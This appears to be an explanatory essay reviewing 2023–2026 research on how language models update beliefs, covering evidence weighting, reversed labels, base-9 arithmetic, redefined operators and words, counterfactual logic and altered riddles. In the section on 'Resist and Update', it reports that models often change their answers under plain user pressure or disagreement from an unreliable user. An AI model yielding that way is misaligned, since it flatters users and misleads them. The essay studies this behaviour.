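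The researchers tested base models, without post-training or extended reasoning, from five families with up to 14.8 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and actual updates, called the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, was higher in larger models, with values of 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. But a correlation can be high even if every update is half the right size. The slope of actual against predicted updates was well below one in every model, with published values from 0.30 to 0.48.

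Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, as a base model in one and an assistant in the other. Its slope for evidence was 0.46, and its weight on the prior was 0.51 for a user's message and 0.11 for a tool's. The tasks were very different, so these numbers don't describe a single update, but they show that one family of models can provide evidence for both complaints.

Some of the shortfall that Imran and colleagues found may come from the measurement. The probability of a text depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the predicted updates. Random error in a predictor flattens the fitted slope, so even a consistent model could have a slope below one. The researchers leave the cause open, but note that the slope was lower when the evidence text was less probable.

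In some tests nobody knows the right size of the update. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence about a hypothesis. The evidence multiplied the odds that Qwen3 without extended reasoning gave to the truth by about 2.7, but multiplied Claude Opus 5's by only 1.4. Starting from even odds, this would raise the probability given to the truth to 73% for Qwen and 58% for Claude. Without a known correct update, we can't tell from the difference alone whether Claude underreacted, Qwen overreacted, or Claude already knew some of what the evidence revealed.

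### The same disagreement as evidence and as pressure

An experimenter can calculate exactly how large an update is warranted by inventing the situation and stating how reliable each source is. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (July 2026) did this with questions whose two possible answers start out equally likely. A model receives clues of stated strength and gives an answer. In one version, a user then disagrees, and the prompt gives that user's reliability. The same disagreement is evidence if the user is usually right but uninformative if the user is right only half the time.

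The table shows how often two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model without extended reasoning, changed their answer.

| What the model saw next | Should it matter? | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same material in a different style | No | 0% | 0% |
| Pressure from the user, without evidence | No | 77% | 91% |
| Disagreement from a user who is right half the time | No | 54% | 92% |
| Disagreement from a reliable expert | Yes | 60% | 92% |
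| Clues that now favour the other answer | Yes | 98% | 92% |

The larger model responded almost perfectly to changed clues, but hardly distinguished an expert from a user whose answers were no better than a coin toss. The smaller one didn't distinguish them at all. Testing with only unreliable users would make these models appear to update too much, while testing with only experts might make the 7B model appear to update too little. The models change a similar share of their answers in both cases.

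In a follow-up, *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (September 2026) show that training can make a model more or less deferential without making it any better at judging sources. They trained the 7B model with examples of resisting pressure and accepting testimony, but the correct responses never depended on how reliable the source was. No setting did well at both rejecting worthless testimony and following reliable sources. One rejected worthless testimony 85% of the time but never followed a reliable source, while another followed reliable sources 97% of the time but never rejected a worthless one.

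They then created training examples in which both the strength of the clues and the reliability of the source varied. A source that is right 75% of the time should change the answer of a model that is 70% sure but not of one that is 80% sure, so the model couldn't learn a fixed response to each reliability. After this training, it made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. It still favoured its original answer somewhat too much, by about 0.1 on the probability scale. It handled percentages it hadn't trained on but did badly with phrases like "3 of 4 comparable cases", so it had learned the rule only for some ways of writing a number. These results come mainly from one small model and the same two researchers.

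### Evidence against an earlier answer

A model may also accept evidence that supports its previous output more readily than evidence that contradicts it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (August 2026) tested for this form of confirmation bias with invented words, so the earlier belief comes from the conversation and not, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, from training.

In an invented example of the format, a model is given the facts that atools normally float and that Deraw is an atool, and answers yes when asked whether Deraw floats. It then receives another fact, which may support the conclusion, so the right answer is still yes, or may describe Deraw as an exception. After each fact the model answers the original question again. In the part of the test discussed here, it also labels the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

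The *bias gap* is a model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after defeating ones, counting only turns where it had just answered yes. GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning, had a gap of 0.94 on rules with exceptions and gave the right answer after only 3.5% of defeating facts. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67 without extended reasoning and 0.01 with it. But GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.67 with extended reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B had a gap of 0.09 without it, so extended reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for a small gap.

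Such gaps may reflect a tendency to repeat answers rather than confirmation bias. The right answer after a supporting fact is the one the model has just given, whereas a defeating fact requires a new one. A model that always repeated its answer would therefore have the maximum gap of 1, even if it ignored supporting and defeating facts equally. GPT-5.1's result is close to that maximum. Asking for a probability after each fact would show whether supporting evidence has a larger effect than defeating evidence.

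The additional question gives some evidence against simple inattention. GPT-5-mini correctly said in 95% of cases that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but it changed its answer correctly in only 20%. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking and using, but here the model gave both replies in the same turn.

That finding depends partly on the order of the questions. When the model had to describe the fact's effect before answering the original question, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the description fell from 97% to 26%. Qwen3-32B's bias gap without extended reasoning rose from 0.67 to 0.82. So a correct label doesn't necessarily show that the model has a stable understanding it then fails to apply.

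### Learned facts and hearsay

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) included several recent ones and asked them for probabilities directly. Each item describes a scene and a conclusion about it. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

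The table shows the average change in the probability of the conclusion, in percentage points. The local models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, were tested on 240 scenes and the others on 120.

| Model and reasoning effort | Supporting fact, learned | Supporting fact, hearsay | Opposing fact, learned | Opposing fact, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
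| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, off | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, none | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

All 15 configurations that Jhang tested moved in the right direction on average, and 13 moved less for hearsay. A Bayesian would also move less for hearsay, since an anonymous speaker may be wrong. In the three newest closed models shown here, hearsay reduced the effect of opposing facts more than the effect of supporting facts. OLMo-2 showed the opposite pattern. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

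Hearsay also raised the rate of updates in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2. An unreliable report should have a smaller effect than a known fact, but usually in the same direction. A model might update the opposite way if it inferred that the speaker had a reason to mislead, though nothing in the wording suggests this.

The paper does not claim that any model's estimates moved too much or too little, because human annotators recorded only whether each fact made the conclusion more or less likely. Percentage points are also a poor scale for comparing updates, because a rise from 94% to 99% requires about nine times as much evidence, in log-odds, as a rise from 50% to 55%. In the three configurations tested first, a quarter or more of the single estimates were at most 5% or at least 95%.

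The form of the question also affected the result. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, OLMo-2's average movement dropped from 20.0 to 6.3 points and Qwen3-8B's from 18.6 to 10.7, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. For the smaller models, even a directly stated probability depends partly on the answer format.

### Several reports

A Bayesian adds up the evidence from several independent reports and reaches the same result whatever their order. A model with a weight below one discounts all its earlier conclusions each time a message arrives. In the invented sum, suppose one tool reports 137 and another, equally reliable, reports 127. A Bayesian ends at its starting odds of 0.19 for 137 against 127. A model with a weight of 0.4 favours whichever number is reported last, with odds of about 0.19 if that is 127 and 3.0 if it is 137.

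Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages on arithmetic and found that later messages did count for more, though the effect sizes differed from the formula's predictions. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. Models largely discounted an exact repeat, which is reasonable because a repeat may contain no new evidence.

How much a further report should count depends on whether its errors are independent of those in earlier reports. Treating shared errors as independent is called *double counting*. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built cases in which two sources give three reports each, every report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how strongly a source's reports are related. If one source's three reports agree and their errors are independent, they should raise an even prior to 86%. If the reports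 are copies, they should raise it only to 65%, as one report would. If the errors are partly dependent, the right figure lies between the two.

The researchers then told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their answers moved further from the exact probabilities. Their average squared error grew by 0.044, almost exactly the error of the counting rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases but became slightly more accurate. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when reports were independent and reduced it when they were copies.

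The two strongest models could thus calculate the right update when the prompt gave them every number they needed. Documents and users rarely state their own error rates, so a model usually has to estimate them. This experiment didn't test whether models can do that.

A correct probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of a coin that has landed heads once in two tosses or twenty times in forty. If every bias of the coin was equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% in both cases. One more head should raise it to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to add evidence and see how far the model's answer moves. In tests on nine open models, the wording of the question could greatly change the result. When a prompt simply stated the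 coin's rate, no later evidence moved the answer to one question. For another question with the same Bayesian answer, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations.

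## Changing the rules, labels and word meanings of a familiar task

The edits described so far changed a fact or added evidence about one. An experimenter can also change how a familiar task works, for example which label goes with which kind of text, how digits carry in a sum, or what a word means. The prior is then the usual way of doing the task, and the memorised answer is the one it produces.

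When a prompt sets a new rule, the usual rule should not influence the answer, just as a memorised fact should not when the prompt stipulates a different one. But an unusual rule may be harder to apply even for a model that never learned the usual one, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the usual rule interfered.

### Reversed labels

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. A prompt might contain 32 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swaps the labels in the examples, so that favourable reviews are marked "negative" and hostile ones "positive". Scoring still used the usual labels, so a model that ignored the examples would score as well as before, and one that followed them perfectly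 would score close to zero.

The results are averages over six tasks with two labels each. When all the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from full reversal. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to about 50%, so the examples weakened their tendency to give the usual labels but didn't reverse it.

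The paper concludes that only large models can override their priors in this way. But the small models may have failed because they had trouble learning any new labelling from examples. When the researchers replaced the two labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual link to film reviews, small models did much worse than with ordinary labels and large ones only slightly worse. The small models' use of the usual labels is therefore weak evidence of a strong prior.

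Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's PaLM with additional training on written instructions. The smallest Flan-PaLM learned new labels better than the smallest PaLM, scoring 9.6 points higher with "foo" and "bar", so inability can't explain its results with reversed labels. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance with reversed labels, while PaLM scored as low as 31%. The extra training seems to have strengthened the usual meaning of the labels more than learning from examples. However, text-davinci-002 was also trained on instructions and didn't show this effect.

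However, nothing in these prompts indicated that the reversal was intentional, so a model could reasonably treat "negative" after a glowing review as a labelling error. Reversed labels can also be harder to follow than ordinary ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), the open LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even with the largest number of examples tested.

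### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models did well, altered one convention in each, and told the model what had changed. In the simplest task, the model adds two-digit numbers in base 9, where the right-hand digit counts units, the next digit counts nines, and no digit is higher than 8.

Take the sum 27 + 35 in base 9:

1. The units are 7 + 5 = 12, which is one nine and three units. Write 3 and carry 1.
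2. The nines are 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The answer is 63.

In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 35 means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. Their sum is 57, or 6 × 9 + 3, which is written as 63 in base 9. The memorised answer, from base 10, is 62. A sum that needs no carrying, such as 23 + 41, is 64 in both bases, so it can't show which base the model used.

A model that answers 62 may not have understood the instruction. The researchers therefore gave each model the same description of the base and asked it the easier question of which number comes next. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 and 29 in base 10. A model that carries in the right places has at least a surface understanding of the convention. The researchers call this a *counterfactual comprehension check*, and each of the eleven tasks has its own.

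The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, in versions from early 2023 without extended reasoning. They did much worse under the altered conventions, whether or not they were asked to think step by step. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstood instructions don't explain its results. The other models passed less consistently. In one task, GPT-4 had to write code that draws an object upside down, and the comprehension check was to draw a straight line at the top of the picture. GPT-4 placed the line correctly but often drew the object, such as a house or a penguin, the right way up.

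The researchers tried to keep the altered tasks as hard as the originals but admit that this isn't always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit, for instance, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Comparing the unusual bases with each other is more informative. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six digits beyond the usual ten, while base 11 needs only one, so it's hard to explain the better results in base 16 except by practice.

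This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but it doesn't show that the habit of using base 10 interferes. A model may fail in base 9 simply because it has seen few such sums. Interference would produce a particular wrong answer, 62 in the example above, but accuracy scores count all wrong answers the same.

Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked sums in the prompt narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases, but the gap remained substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains from adding examples were levelling off. The researchers expect that people could adapt to the new conventions if they had enough time, but they didn't test any people.

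### Rare words as correct answers

An experimenter can hold difficulty constant by keeping the rule the same and varying only how common the right answer is. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model without extended reasoning. In one task, the model decodes a word by shifting each letter back one place in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel".

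The model decoded common words better than rare ones, even though rare words take no more steps to decode. McCoy and colleagues had described this pattern in 2023. The prior here concerns which strings of text are likely, and nothing in the prompt contradicts a fact.

The model showed a similar preference when it counted letters. It did well when the number of letters was a multiple of ten and scored 0% for most other numbers. Zhang and colleagues infer that it can count some sequences and that its prior then steers it away from the rest. But a model that estimated the length and rounded to the nearest ten would produce the same peaks in accuracy.

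They then tried two remedies. One was to add the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. The other was to fine-tune a single layer of the model on examples whose answers did not appear in the test.

| Task | Original prompt | With the added sentence | After fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
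| Decoding a shifted word | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Forming a word from initials | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about how to count or form an acronym, so the large gains on those two tasks suggest that the model could already do more than its answers showed. Gains from fine-tuning are weaker evidence, because fine-tuning may also have taught the model the task. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters, two tasks whose answers are all rare strings. The gains there were smaller, which supports their view, although multiplication may just be harder to learn from a few thousand examples.

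They also tried the internal direction that Minder and colleagues had used to switch models between answering from the prompt and answering from memory. Accuracy was 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, no better than the original model's. The bias towards common words may therefore have a different cause from the preference for remembered facts.

### Programs with redefined operators

When a task uses computer programs, an experimenter can state the changed rule exactly and compute the correct answer with software. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, does this with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. A model receives a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules that define each operator, and has to give the final value of every variable.

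There are three versions of each program. This simplified example shows how they differ:

| Version | Line in the program | Rule in the prompt | Final value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | x = 7 + 2 | + adds | 9 |
| Swapped | x = 7 + 2 | + subtracts | 5 |
| Novel symbol | x = 7 ◊ 2 | ◊ adds | 9 |

The swapped version exchanges the meanings of several pairs of operators, including plus and minus, "less than" and "greater than", and "and" and "or". The novel version replaces operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely occur in text. It is a neutral control because the model has to look up each symbol in the rules but has no memorised meaning to override.

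As in the base-9 test, the researchers first checked that the models understood the notation, by having them match formal rules to plain-English descriptions with five options each time. Most models scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules, but Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90% on part of the check.

The main test covered eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives results for six of them on 162 short programs written by people, with the rules stated in the more detailed of two notations. The last two columns split the total drop into a part due to unfamiliar symbols (standard minus novel) and a part due to conflict with the usual meaning (novel minus swapped).

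| Model | Extended reasoning | Standard | Novel symbols | Swapped | Cost of unfamiliarity | Cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | None | 77% | 48% | 2% | 29 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | On | 95% | 77% | 3% | 18 | 74 |
| QwQ 32B | On | 98% | 86% | 7% | 12 | 79 |
| o3-mini | On | 100% | 95% | 63% | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 100% | 99% | 79% | 1 | 20 |
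| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 99% | 100% | 98% | −1 | 2 |

The paper's abstract mentions drops of as much as 40 to 60 points, but several here are larger. For five of the six models, most of the drop remains after subtracting the drop caused by unfamiliar symbols alone. The comparison probably understates the effect of the conflict, because the rare letters in the novel version split into more tokens and make it longer. These results are better evidence of interference than the base-9 sums, which had no such control.

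A model that scores 2% may still have followed the new rules at some steps, because a typical program here takes about 20 steps and one slip can make the final answer wrong. A model that applied the right rule 90% of the time at each of 20 steps would get only about 12% of programs entirely right. The effect was smaller in a task where models only had to identify which rules apply, without tracking changing values. With the less detailed notation, the distilled Qwen model's score fell from 79% to 66% on that task and from 93% to 21% on final values.

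The notation also made a large difference. QwQ 32B scored 7% on swapped programs with the detailed rules but 71% with the coarser ones. o3-mini did better with the detailed rules, scoring 63% compared with 41%. As with the false capitals, testing a model with only one presentation of the conflict can be misleading.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the habit in models without an extended-reasoning mode. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason this way raised its score on standard programs from 25% to 77%, but its score on swapped ones fell from 5% to 2%. Results for models with extended reasoning ranged from almost complete failure to Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores.

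The objection that unusual rules are just harder is mostly wrong for the short programs but largely right for the benchmark's long ones, which were randomly generated and have a median length of 794 lines. On these, using the same detailed notation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with standard operators, 47% with novel symbols and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17%. Most of the loss appears with the novel symbols, which have no old meaning to interfere.

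### When "doctor" means "forest"

Legal and technical documents often give an ordinary word a special meaning. Even when a model follows the definition, the word's usual meaning may reduce the model's support for the right answer, and an accuracy score would not show this. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures this reduction. Its design borrows from the Stroop test in psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and take longer if the word names a different colour.

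In one item, a glossary in the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest". The model is told to use only this glossary and complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The candidate answers are "forest", which fits the glossary, and "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. The neutral control replaces "doctor" with a word such as "class" in both the definition and the question. The candidates stay the same, so any difference in how common or how long they are cancels out.

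For each prompt, Wang calculates a margin:

margin = log *P*(forest) − log *P*(hospital)

The *interference* is the margin with the neutral word minus the margin with "doctor". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model without extended reasoning, the margin averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference is 8.61.

These are natural logarithms, so a margin of 16.64 means that the model gave "forest" about 17 million times the probability of "hospital". With "doctor" in the prompt, the ratio fell to about 3,000. "Forest" was still much more probable, so a test that recorded only which of the two words was more probable would find no effect.

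The question is slightly odd, because if "doctor" means "forest", a related word would more naturally be "tree". But this affects both versions equally, so the comparison is still fair. The margin also covers only two words, so it doesn't show what the model would write if it could answer freely.

Wang used 176 items with four wordings each and tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral families. None has an extended-reasoning mode. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 in the larger Gemma assistant to 2.71 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which correspond to factors of about 4 and 15 in the odds. The doctor item is therefore an unusually strong case. The wording mattered here too. Interference averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the definition as a rule in a game and 1.75 when the definition appeared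 as part of a technical document.

Wang measured the strength of the prior by asking the model for a word related to "doctor", without any definition, and recording how much it preferred "hospital" to "forest". The last column of the table shows how much the interference grows per unit of this preference.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Usual associate | Average interference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
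| Unrelated meaning | doctor means forest | hospital | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or a name | jaguar means car | animal | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | thread means process | sewing | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| Opposite | small means big | tiny | 1.16 | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, stronger habits go with more interference, as expected if the old meaning causes the loss. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this, because every item involves the same operation of substituting one word for another. The relation held after controlling for word frequency, length, wording and model family. However, the experiment didn't set the strength of the prior, so something else about the words could still contribute.

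The slope for opposites was indistinguishable from zero. Opposites also had the smallest average effect, and the effect was negative in one of the 11 models. The reason is unclear because these items used a different question, which asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of a word related to it. Opposites are also closely associated in ordinary text, so models may readily produce "big" after "small" even without a definition.

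The slopes resemble the weight on the prior in Kawada and Kellis's formula. A slope of 0.2 would mean that a fifth of the old preference, measured in log-odds, remains after the definition. A stipulated definition should leave none of it, though uncertain evidence should leave far more than a fifth. Wang makes a similar distinction between definitions and uncertain evidence but cautions that the experiments don't estimate such weights.

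Wang also used activation patching, the method of copying internal states from one run into another, to find out which states could undo the loss. This part covered five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and only the items with opposites. For each item, Wang copied states from the neutral run into the run with the redefined word and calculated the recovery:

*R* = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

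A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin, and 0 means it had no effect. Wang patched the states at three places in the prompt: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question. Patching all three gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. At the same layer, patching the best pair gave 0.59 to 0.89.

Full recovery is partly expected, because two of the three patched places are where the prompts differ. Copying their states at an early layer is close to replacing the redefined word with the neutral one. The third place, the new meaning, is more informative because "big" appears in both versions of the prompt and only its context changes. When Wang took the state for that word from a different item and kept the other two patches, recovery fell in all 142 cases and averaged below zero in every model.

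The separate scores of the two candidate words show why. In the Gemma base model, the correct patch lowered the score of the old associate ("tiny" in the example) by 3.7 and left the score of the new meaning ("big") almost unchanged. The patch with the wrong state lowered the old associate's score by 6.0, but it also lowered the new meaning's score by 8.0. Lowering the old associate's score is therefore not enough, because the new meaning's score must also be preserved. But the wrong state usually came from a definition with a different new meaning, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the link between the two words from the effect of which new word was used. And since prior strength made no difference for opposites, the patching can't explain why it did for the other three kinds.

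### Reasoning from false premises

Logic puzzles can also set a stated rule against what a model has memorised. From "all pigs are birds" and "all birds can fly" it follows that all pigs can fly, even though this is false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 such problems. Its generator starts from real categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and reverses their order in half the cases to produce statements like "all cats are Siamese".

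The team tested 11 models on this set and five existing sets, and told them to reason only from the premises. Most of the models had no extended reasoning, though o3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did. When the conclusion followed from the premises, average accuracy was 72% if the conclusion was true in reality and 58% if it was false.

The researchers reject the idea that false premises are simply harder. The gap did not grow when they lengthened the chains of reasoning, which rules out one form of the objection, that models lose track of long deductions when the content is strange. But the gap did vary with the type of logic, from minimal for the plainest rule, "if A then B; A; therefore B", to more than 30 points for two rules that involve negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B". Problems with negation were also harder overall, with an accuracy of 73% compared with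 84% for the others. Conflict with belief therefore seems to lower accuracy most where the logic is already difficult, so the two explanations are compatible.

Invalid arguments are a better way to separate the two explanations. Take one whose conclusion is false in reality, such as "all pigs are birds; some birds can fly; therefore all pigs can fly". Models should also do badly on this if false statements make logic harder, but they should do well if they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, because disbelief leads them to the right answer. CounterLogic contains equal numbers of all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments and true or false conclusions, but the 14-point gap comes only from valid arguments.

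In 2023, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked models whether they considered the premises and conclusions in an existing set of logic problems true, then checked which of these beliefs predicted the models' mistakes. The models were right more often when their belief about the conclusion matched the correct verdict, which is some evidence for the explanation from belief. They also did worse when more of the premises were false or uncertain, but this is consistent with either explanation.

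CounterLogic also lacks a neutral control with made-up or unfamiliar categories, so the gap could arise because true conclusions help, because false ones hurt, or both. Adding one might not settle the matter, since invented words lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy more than false statements did.

Asking models first whether the conclusion was believable, and only then whether it followed, cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The extra question should not have helped much if the models had lacked the logical ability. Like the effect of the sentence about prior knowledge in the counting task, this result suggests that part of the failure lies in how models use an ability they have.

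A task is harder when a model has to set aside one memorised fact but keep using others. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it would fail if it ignored everything it had memorised.

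They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with extended reasoning on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question came with a premise of one of four kinds:

| Premise | Question | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Known: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| New: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
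| Contradictory: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

The new premises are close to a neutral control because they concern things few people have firm beliefs about, such as what Timmy eats when it rains. Accuracy on them was well below 90%, so part of the failure comes from combining an unfamiliar premise with stored knowledge. Contradicting stored knowledge lowered accuracy further, to about the level of guessing.

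I would not read too much into the exact figure of 50%.

Some of the questions have no clearly right answer. Someone told to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand could defend either "yes" or "no" to the question about cactuses, and the prompt invited the models to extrapolate beyond what it stated. In addition, a language model generated the chains of events, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

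Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new premises to about 90% but barely helped with contradictory ones. To find out why, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on invented facts, which ruled out any influence from assistant training. They then fine-tuned these networks on questions with changed premises. The networks soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever name appeared in the premise, and they never did well when the premise was irrelevant. But when the researchers mixed such questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question. Networks of this type can therefore learn when to ignore a stored fact, at least in a small artificial world.

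## Famous riddles and known maths problems with one detail changed

The memorised answer to a famous riddle is usually a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. Changing the day he leaves to Monday is a prior reversal that makes a plainer answer right, which is that he left the day after he arrived.

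In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

The idea comes from tests of models that interpret images. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed such models pictures that resemble well-known optical illusions but are not illusions, such as two circles that look different in size and actually are. Many of the models still reported an illusion.

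Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses and agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240. The researchers also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

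| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74% | 51% | 3% |
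| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |

On average, the models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Over both sets together, the scores were almost equal, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so an ordinary test score would have hidden that models tend to fail on the altered riddles and people on the genuine ones. Pair accuracy might hide this too, since by the limits given earlier it lies between 36% and 51% for the models and between 31% and 51% for people.

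In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the response used a trick or some other non-literal reading. Most of people's errors on the genuine riddles (57.6%) came from taking the question literally.

### Strict and permissive marking

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per item, which they call strict coding. While marking, they found that some items had other sensible answers, so their main results, including those above, use a permissive key that also accepts them. For the cowboy who leaves on Monday, the strict key accepts only that Monday follows Sunday. The permissive key also accepts that he rode a horse called Sunday and left on a Monday. A model that repeats the old trick can therefore get credit where the trick still works.

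Changing the marking scheme after seeing the answers gives little reason for suspicion here, because the change made the result weaker. Under strict marking, people scored 36.7% on genuine riddles and 77.4% on altered ones, and the models' gap was also wider than under the revised marking. People's scores on genuine riddles depend a good deal on the marking scheme, but the contrast with the models does not.

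The reasoning-type labels are less reliable than the accuracy scores. By the researchers' own key, five of the 30 genuine riddles have a literal answer. In one, you have to find the number that stays the same when you add it to itself and multiply by 4, and the answer is zero.

### Continuing a riddle from its first words

A closed-book check removes the supporting text, but a riddle has none, so Fascendini and colleagues tested whether each model had memorised the riddle's wording. They gave the model the first 40% of the words and asked it to continue the text exactly. In a trial run, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

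Each continuation received a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as almost word for word. All nine models could continue a riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were other riddles that none of them could continue.

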